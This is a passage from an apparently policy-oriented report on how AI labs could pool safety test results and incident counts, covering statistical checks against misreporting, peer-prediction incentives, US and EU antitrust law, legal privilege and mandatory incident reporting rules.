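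For AI incidents, the estimate will probably be too low, because notorious failures tend to reach everybody. Suppose the true total is 184 incidents, of which 16 are notorious:

| | True number | In the pool | In the outside source | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notorious incidents | 16 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Quiet incidents | 168 | 28 | 18 | 3 |
| All incidents | 184 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 100, and the pool seems to have caught 40% of the incidents when it actually caught 22%. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the right answers, 16 and 168. But the second estimate depends on three matches, so in practice it would be very uncertain.

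Swedish data on work injuries show this kind of difference. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, compared a national register with an insurer's records. They estimated that 18.1% of injuries that needed no specialist or hospital care appeared in neither source, compared with 3.4% of those that put people in the hospital.

The opposite error occurs if labs use the pool mainly for incidents the press hasn't heard about, because press reports and the pool will then overlap too little. A third source can help detect either problem, and the French review strongly recommends using at least three.

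Public collections of AI incidents are not an ideal outside source. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with company filings, warns that such collections rely on press coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking organizations. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, one research site supplied the largest block of records. Near misses inside a lab may have no chance of appearing in either collection, so the method can't estimate how many there are. Hospitals that use a vendor's product may be a better check on that vendor, because they see some of the same failures independently.

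Somebody also has to decide which reports describe the same event. Norway's researchers could match deaths by national identity number, but AI incidents have no equivalent identifier. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's automated monitor may split one incident into several entries when articles about it appear more than a few days apart, while the AI Incident Database sometimes groups related events together. If the pool recognized only eight of the 12 matches in the first example, its estimate would rise from 100 to 150. A pool that holds only encrypted totals cannot match incidents, so its members would have to submit a coded description of each one.

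### Using a median

A pool can also limit the damage from a lie by publishing a median instead of an average. In the earlier example, six labs take the same test and have 8, 9, 10, 12, 14 and 127 unsafe answers. The average is 30 and the median is 11. If the lab with 8 unsafe answers reports a million instead, the average becomes useless, but the median rises only to 13.

Medians are difficult to compute from hidden figures. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh proved that if *n* members have figures between 1 and *n*, any encoding that lets the servers recover the exact median from a sum must grow almost in proportion to *n*. That length is hardly a problem for six labs, which could add up histograms, as in the earlier hospital example, with a separate range for each possible count. The result would reveal all six counts, but not which lab reported each one. Secure comparisons could reveal only the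 median, but they take more computation.

The larger problem is that a median ignores real outliers as well as false ones. The median is 11 whether the worst lab has 127 unsafe answers or 15. If that lab falsely reports 10, the median falls only to 10, because it barely reflected the lab's true count in the first place. Medians are even less useful for rare incidents. If four of six labs have none, the median is zero no matter how many the other two have.

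The manipulation of LIBOR showed that trimming extreme figures doesn't stop small or coordinated lies. A safety pool would do better to audit extreme figures than to discard them. If it publishes both the median and the average, a large gap between them, such as 11 versus 30, will at least show that one or more labs are very different from the rest.

### Paying members to predict one another

Peer prediction is a way to reward honesty when nobody can check the truth. Simply paying members whose reports agree can encourage lying. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) uses an example that is easy to adapt to AI testing.

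Suppose several labs test the same model, which is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable model passes a lab's test 85% of the time, and an unreliable one passes 45% of the time. The model fails lab A's test. Lab A now thinks the model is probably unreliable, but still sees a 54% chance that it will pass lab B's test. If the pool rewards labs for agreeing, lab A can expect a higher reward for reporting a pass than for reporting its true result.

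Miller and colleagues pay for prediction instead. The operator uses A's report to calculate how likely B is to report a pass, and pays A according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to what B then reports. If A honestly reports a failure, the calculated chance of a pass is 54%. If A falsely reports a pass, it is 71%. Since A believes that 54% is right, its expected scores are

- honest report: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69
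- false report: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 ≈ −0.76

A therefore does better by being honest, as long as it expects B to be honest. The operator can add a constant so that nobody has to pay.

But the advantage is small. If A gains 10 units from reporting a pass, the operator has to multiply the scores by about 145 to outweigh that gain. A's payment for a reported pass would then vary by about 130 units depending on what B reported.

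The labs can also do better by lying together. If every lab always reports a pass, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, every time, while honest labs average −0.63. Miller and colleagues show that the operator can prevent this gain by making members fund one another's payments, so the group as a whole can't gain. But labs that always report a pass still save the cost of testing and make the model look safe, which may be what they want. The operator could also wait until everyone has reported to reveal whose reports it will compare, but in a pool of three, each lab has only two possible partners. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca, 2014) studies payments that resist collusion by some or all participants, but for large groups.

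Labs can give matching reports without doing the work or conspiring. Gao and colleagues point out that students might grade essays by their grammar because it is easy to see and other students will see the same thing. Labs could likewise pass any model from a respected developer without running the test. Gao and colleagues proved that when participants share such an easily observed signal, no payment rule in a broad class that uses only their reports can guarantee that honesty earns everyone the most.

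Experiments on peer prediction have had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which online workers told the truth more often with no incentive to do so than under peer prediction. Gao and colleagues say other studies have found honest reporting.

Peer prediction also requires several members to observe the same thing, which rules out most of what labs would report about their own models. It might suit hospitals that use the same vendor's product. But a pool that can run even occasional audits may not need it. Gao and colleagues found that paying a fixed reward unless a trusted checker examines the report gives stronger incentives, with fewer checks, than combining checks with the peer-prediction methods they studied.

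### Which check suits which data?

| Check | Evaluation scores | Incident counts | Written reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity proof | Rejects impossible scores | Rejects counts above the limit | Can check coded fields, but not the story |
| Commitment and random audit | Auditor can repeat the test and ask about unreported runs | Auditor can compare the count with system logs, but may miss unrecorded events | Auditor can compare the report with the records of the event |
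| Independent measurement | The best check, if the lab tests the model it sells | Works only for events that software can count | Rarely possible |
| Capture–recapture | Does not apply | Estimates how many are missing, if a suitable outside source exists | Estimates how many are missing, but does not detect false ones |
| Median | Limits absurd scores, but hides the worst lab | Often zero when incidents are rare | Does not apply |
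| Peer prediction | Possible if several members test the same system | Rarely possible, because members see different incidents | Possible only for ratings of something that several members saw |

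## What do competition law and legal privilege allow?

American competition law probably lets rival labs pool most safety data, as long as they leave out prices and release plans and each lab decides for itself how to respond to the results. Federal law keeps some reports that hospitals prepare for safety organizations from being used in lawsuits, but no comparable privilege covers an AI lab's evaluation results.

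### Why exchanges between rivals look suspicious

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal *per se*, so companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

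Exchanges of information usually fall under the rule of reason, but they can be illegal even without an agreement on price. If two labs know each other's planned prices, neither has to worry that the other will undercut it, so both can charge more. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes that had told one another, on request, what they were charging particular customers. An exchange is riskier when a few companies dominate the market and when the data are recent, detailed and traceable to one company. A pool of leading AI labs would carry some of this risk from the start because their market is concentrated.

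Both government agencies and customers can sue, and customers can recover three times their losses. This helps explain why company lawyers are cautious even about exchanges that a court would probably allow.

Unlike prices, safety data can help a rival fix a flaw without showing it how to avoid competing. But some safety data contain commercial information. The ratings in this table are rough judgments based on general principles, not on court rulings about AI.

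| Data | What a rival could learn | Likely concern |
|---|---|---|
| Attack samples that work on released models | Which flaws to look for | Low |
| Incident counts without product details | How often things go wrong | Low |
| Failure rates of named, released models | How good a competing product is | Moderate |
| Number of customer runs | How much customers use a product | Moderate to high, because it resembles sales data |
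| Capability scores of unreleased models | What a rival will soon sell | High |
| Prices, costs and release dates | How and when a rival will compete | Highest |

A pool needs the number of runs to calculate a failure rate, but the number of customer runs shows how much business a lab has. The number of runs in a planned test is harmless to share because the lab chooses it. A pool could use secure aggregation to add up the labs' failures and runs, then publish only the overall rate.

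Test results for unreleased models are harder to share. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025. Warnings about a model are most useful before its release, but that is also when its test results are most valuable to competitors.

### The old safety zone, applied to six labs

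In 1996 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of antitrust law, described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages among health care providers. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey that met these conditions:

- A third party ran it.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published figure.
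- No provider accounted for more than 25% of any figure, on a weighted basis.
- Nobody could identify a provider's data from the results.

Companies in other industries came to treat these conditions as a rule of thumb. Suppose six labs apply them to the earlier example, in which an institute gives each lab's model the same 2,000 prompts and the models give 8, 9, 10, 12, 14 and 127 unsafe answers. The institute is a third party, and it can wait three months. Each lab contributes 16.7% of the answers, so the combined failure rate arguably passes the 25% test. But one lab accounts for 127 of the 180 unsafe answers, or 71%, so the total number of unsafe answers fails it.

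Leaving that lab out doesn't solve the problem. The other five labs have 53 unsafe answers in total, and the lab with 14 accounts for 26.4% of them. With only five contributors, the average share is 20%, which leaves little room for the labs' shares to differ. Excluding the lab would also have removed the most important result from the pool.

A pool based on customer use could fail the condition even for the combined rate. If one lab handles 40% of all runs, it has 40% of the weight. To pass, the other five labs together would need at least three times as many runs as the largest lab. Members could check this with a secure comparison that keeps their figures private, but if the pool then refused to publish, everyone would know that one lab had more than a quarter of the runs.

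A survey outside the safety zone was not automatically illegal. The three-month delay makes little sense for a jailbreak, which is not price information and may need an immediate fix, but the conditions are still useful for deciding how much detail to publish.

### The agencies withdrew their guidance

The Justice Department withdrew the health care statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. A department official argued that algorithms had made older data more valuable to competitors, so a three-month delay no longer offered much protection. Later that year the department sued Agri Stats, which compiles anonymized reports for meat processors, alleging that the reports helped the processors limit competition. So removing names and hiring a third party may not satisfy a regulator.

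In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. Those guidelines included one safety zone for collaborators with a combined market share of no more than 20% and another for research projects with at least three independent rivals. Felstead doubts that either would have helped the leading labs. But companies also lost the guidelines' explanation of how officials would analyze a collaboration.

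The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that several research organizations, including RAND, urged them to address AI security. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security when that article appeared in the summer. In November, antitrust experts surveyed by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, were still asking for it.

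### Does the uncertainty stop labs from sharing?

Felstead thinks most safety collaborations would survive a legal challenge, but that the fear of one is enough to deter them. The proposed remedies are:

- an exemption for AI safety information, modeled on one for cybersecurity;
- wider protection for joint research, including some pauses in development;
- new guidelines with a safe harbor for safety research;
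- business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a specific plan.

The most direct evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation is testimony from Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum. He said the law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". This is compatible with the April reports that three labs were sharing evidence of copying. An article in Just Security adds that employees of leading labs often blame their lawyers' antitrust worries, though only off the record. Its writers helped develop the proposal behind a bill on the subject, and they acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may also keep labs from cooperating.

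A pool may have better options than the informal exchanges these writers mostly discuss. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and a venture that notifies the government can limit its liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. The law covers the collection and exchange of research information. It excludes data on sales, costs and prices unless the venture reasonably needs them, and that exception might cover run counts.

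Just Security objects that the law rarely suits AI researchers, who need to exchange findings quickly and without formal contracts, and that review letters often take months. Both objections make sense for an urgent warning about a jailbreak, but they are weaker for a pool with a written agreement, fixed questions and quarterly results, since such projects usually take a year or more to set up anyway. In 2014 the Justice Department told the company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge a platform on which businesses would share reports of cyberattacks. That letter is a useful precedent for pooling reports of AI incidents.

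Most antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities, but many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. The report doesn't give the number of respondents. Such agreements are much riskier than pooling test results, so experts who think ordinary law can handle them would presumably say the same about pooling most safety data.

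One respondent warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defense in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. So labs can't assume that a court will excuse a restraint on competition because it reduces risk.

Officials and critics also suspect that the largest labs want to protect themselves from smaller rivals. Godoy reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Felstead had seen some hope for new guidelines in Ferguson's vote against withdrawing the old ones. That vote is compatible with his suspicion of exemptions,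 because guidelines explain the law without suspending it.

The administration responded similarly to companies that wanted a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

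These critics mainly attacked joint slowdowns and self-regulation, but their suspicion could also apply to a pool. If six large labs learn from one another's failures and keep smaller developers out, they gain an advantage unrelated to making better products. Admitting smaller labs on equal terms would weaken this objection and also make each member's figures easier to hide.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

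Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would exempt some cooperation on AI security from antitrust law. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could exchange information in good faith about six kinds of danger:

- theft or misuse of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran;
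- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- loss of people's ability to monitor or control an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other dangers;
- unauthorized access that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries.

A pool of test results on biological weapons or loss of control would probably qualify for the bill's exemption. Results on how often chatbots invent facts would not, nor would most hospital data about misread scans. A pool that mixed topics could lose the exemption, because the exchange must serve a covered purpose almost exclusively. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove this in court, and would also need internal controls to limit other uses of the information it received. The bill does not protect exchanges of price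 or cost information.

The exemption would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first told the Justice Department which danger they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the dangers overall.

Google has endorsed the bill, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists it as waiting in the Senate Judiciary Committee. Supporters also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) contains one nearly identical to that in S. 5105, but it would have required companies to notify the FTC as well. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had secured a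 narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year.

### Sharing data is not agreeing to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued them in California on behalf of other subscribers. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

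The plaintiffs object to an alleged agreement among the companies to slow down, not to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They will have to prove that the agreement exists, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior by competitors is not enough by itself. Four executives endorsed one idea on the same day, which looks like coordination, but supporting a proposal in public is not necessarily a promise to carry it out.

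The same distinction matters for what members do with a pool's results. Felstead discusses several versions of a coordinated pause, which have very different legal risks:

- A lab that sees a worrying result and decides alone to delay its model has made no agreement.
- Labs that sign a contract to stop whenever one model fails a test are limiting output, which courts ordinarily condemn *per se*.
- If each lab separately promises a shared auditor that it will stop when any lab's model fails, the effect is much the same. An independent auditor and objective tests might still persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.
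- Labs that stop because a law requires it do not break antitrust law.

A pool's operator could easily become the shared auditor if its rules set out how members should respond to an alert. Sending out the result and letting each lab decide how to respond would be safer. If a joint halt became necessary, the government could order one. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Representative Trahan's office (2026).

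### European competition rules

EU law is stricter in some ways. A company can break the rules by giving a competitor sensitive information even once, and the competitor can break them by accepting it without objection. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat old and aggregated data as less risky, but they contain no numerical safety zone like the American one.

In 2006, Europe's highest court considered a register through which Spanish lenders shared records of borrowers' debts. The court said that such a register was generally acceptable if the market was not highly concentrated, lenders could not identify one another from the data, and all lenders had access on equal terms. A pool of hundreds of hospitals could probably meet these conditions, but a pool of six leading labs would struggle to meet the first two.

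In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. The three companies had held technical meetings about a fluid that cleans the exhaust, and the Commission accepted some of what they discussed there, such as a common design for the tank's filler neck. Similarly, AI labs could agree on a common safety test, but they could not agree that nobody will do better than the minimum score.

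### What a court can force members to reveal

An antitrust exemption would not stop an injured person's lawyer from demanding a lab's incident records. The Banks–Schiff bill keeps companies' notices to the Justice Department confidential but creates no privilege for the data they exchange. A company's communications with its lawyers are usually privileged, but the company may lose that protection if it shows them to a rival.

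Hospitals have more protection under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which created a privilege for material they prepare for Patient Safety Organizations (PSOs) and for a PSO's own analysis. The privilege does not cover original records, such as a patient's chart, or information the hospital keeps separately for another purpose.

Courts have disagreed about what the privilege covers. In 2014 Kentucky's highest court held that it did not cover an incident report that state rules required. Two years later, the court said that a hospital could keep its other safety analysis privileged if it met the state's reporting requirements. Florida's constitution gives patients access to records of medical errors, and in 2017 the state's highest court held that the federal law did not override this right. A federal appeals court took a broader view in 2024, ruling that documents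 could be privileged even if the hospital also used them for other purposes.

A hospital that studies an AI tool's mistakes as part of its work with a PSO could probably claim the privilege. The tool's raw logs probably wouldn't qualify, nor would a test the hospital ran separately to choose a product. An AI lab can't claim the privilege for its own tests, because it is not a health care provider.

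The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust claims and other lawsuits over sharing information about signs of a cyberattack and defensive measures. A jailbreak might qualify as a method of defeating a security control, and Felstead sees some merit in applying the law to exchanges between labs. Just Security says the law does not cover current AI risks. Even on Felstead's reading, the law would be hard to apply to a failure rate on ordinary safety questions.

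The 2015 law is also an unreliable basis for pooling results, since it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and still depends on short renewals. A draft House bill would extend it through fiscal 2035, but ArcaMax reports that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal.

| Law | Protection from antitrust claims | Protection of contributions in court | Does it cover AI evaluation results? |
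|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason, and lower damages after notice | None | Probably, in a joint research venture |
| Patient Safety Act of 2005 | None | Strong, but courts disagree about its limits | Only a health care provider's work for a PSO |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption, until it expires | Bars some lawsuits over sharing, but creates no general privilege | Perhaps some attack samples, but not failure rates |
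| Banks–Schiff bill | An exemption, if it passes | None for the shared data | Only results about the listed dangers |

Secure aggregation offers some protection without a new law, because the pool's operator can't hand over a lab's figures if it never had them. But a court can still order the lab to produce its own records. A lab that writes a frank new analysis for the pool may also create evidence against itself. Contributing only counts from existing records avoids this, but leaves out the explanation that other members need to prevent the same failure.

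### Do mandatory reports help or hurt a pool?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office may share them with other parts of government.

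Starting in 2027, the office must publish an annual summary without naming the companies. This is a pool with a trusted operator, but it is small because the law covers few developers. As with other small pools, readers may guess which developer had an incident, particularly if the press has already covered it.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It also sets reporting duties for high-risk systems, although medical devices mostly follow their own rules. Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Neither the Act nor SB 53 gives a company a general privilege to keep its underlying records from being used in a lawsuit.

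The Frontier Model Forum worries that sharing information could trigger a duty to report. SB 53 partly avoids this problem because its duty depends on the incident, whether or not the lab has told a rival. But a message to the pool could prove when the lab discovered the incident, and therefore that it reported late. Lawyers might tell staff to wait until the official report is ready before messaging the pool.

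Mandatory reporting can also make pooling easier. A lab that has already investigated an incident and written it up for a regulator can share it with less extra work, and a legal definition of an incident gives members a common starting point for counting. The definition helps less if each government uses a different one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts share core priorities, but this does not guarantee that their incident counts will match.

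SB 53 leaves most of a pool's material to voluntary sharing. Several of its categories of reportable incidents require death or injury, and its category for deceptive models excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. Most near misses and nearly all evaluation results therefore fall outside the duty to report. A much broader duty would collect more of them, but it could also weaken legal protection for what labs share. If Congress gave AI labs a privilege like the one in Kentucky's hospital cases, courts might refuse to apply it to anything that another law already required the labs to report.
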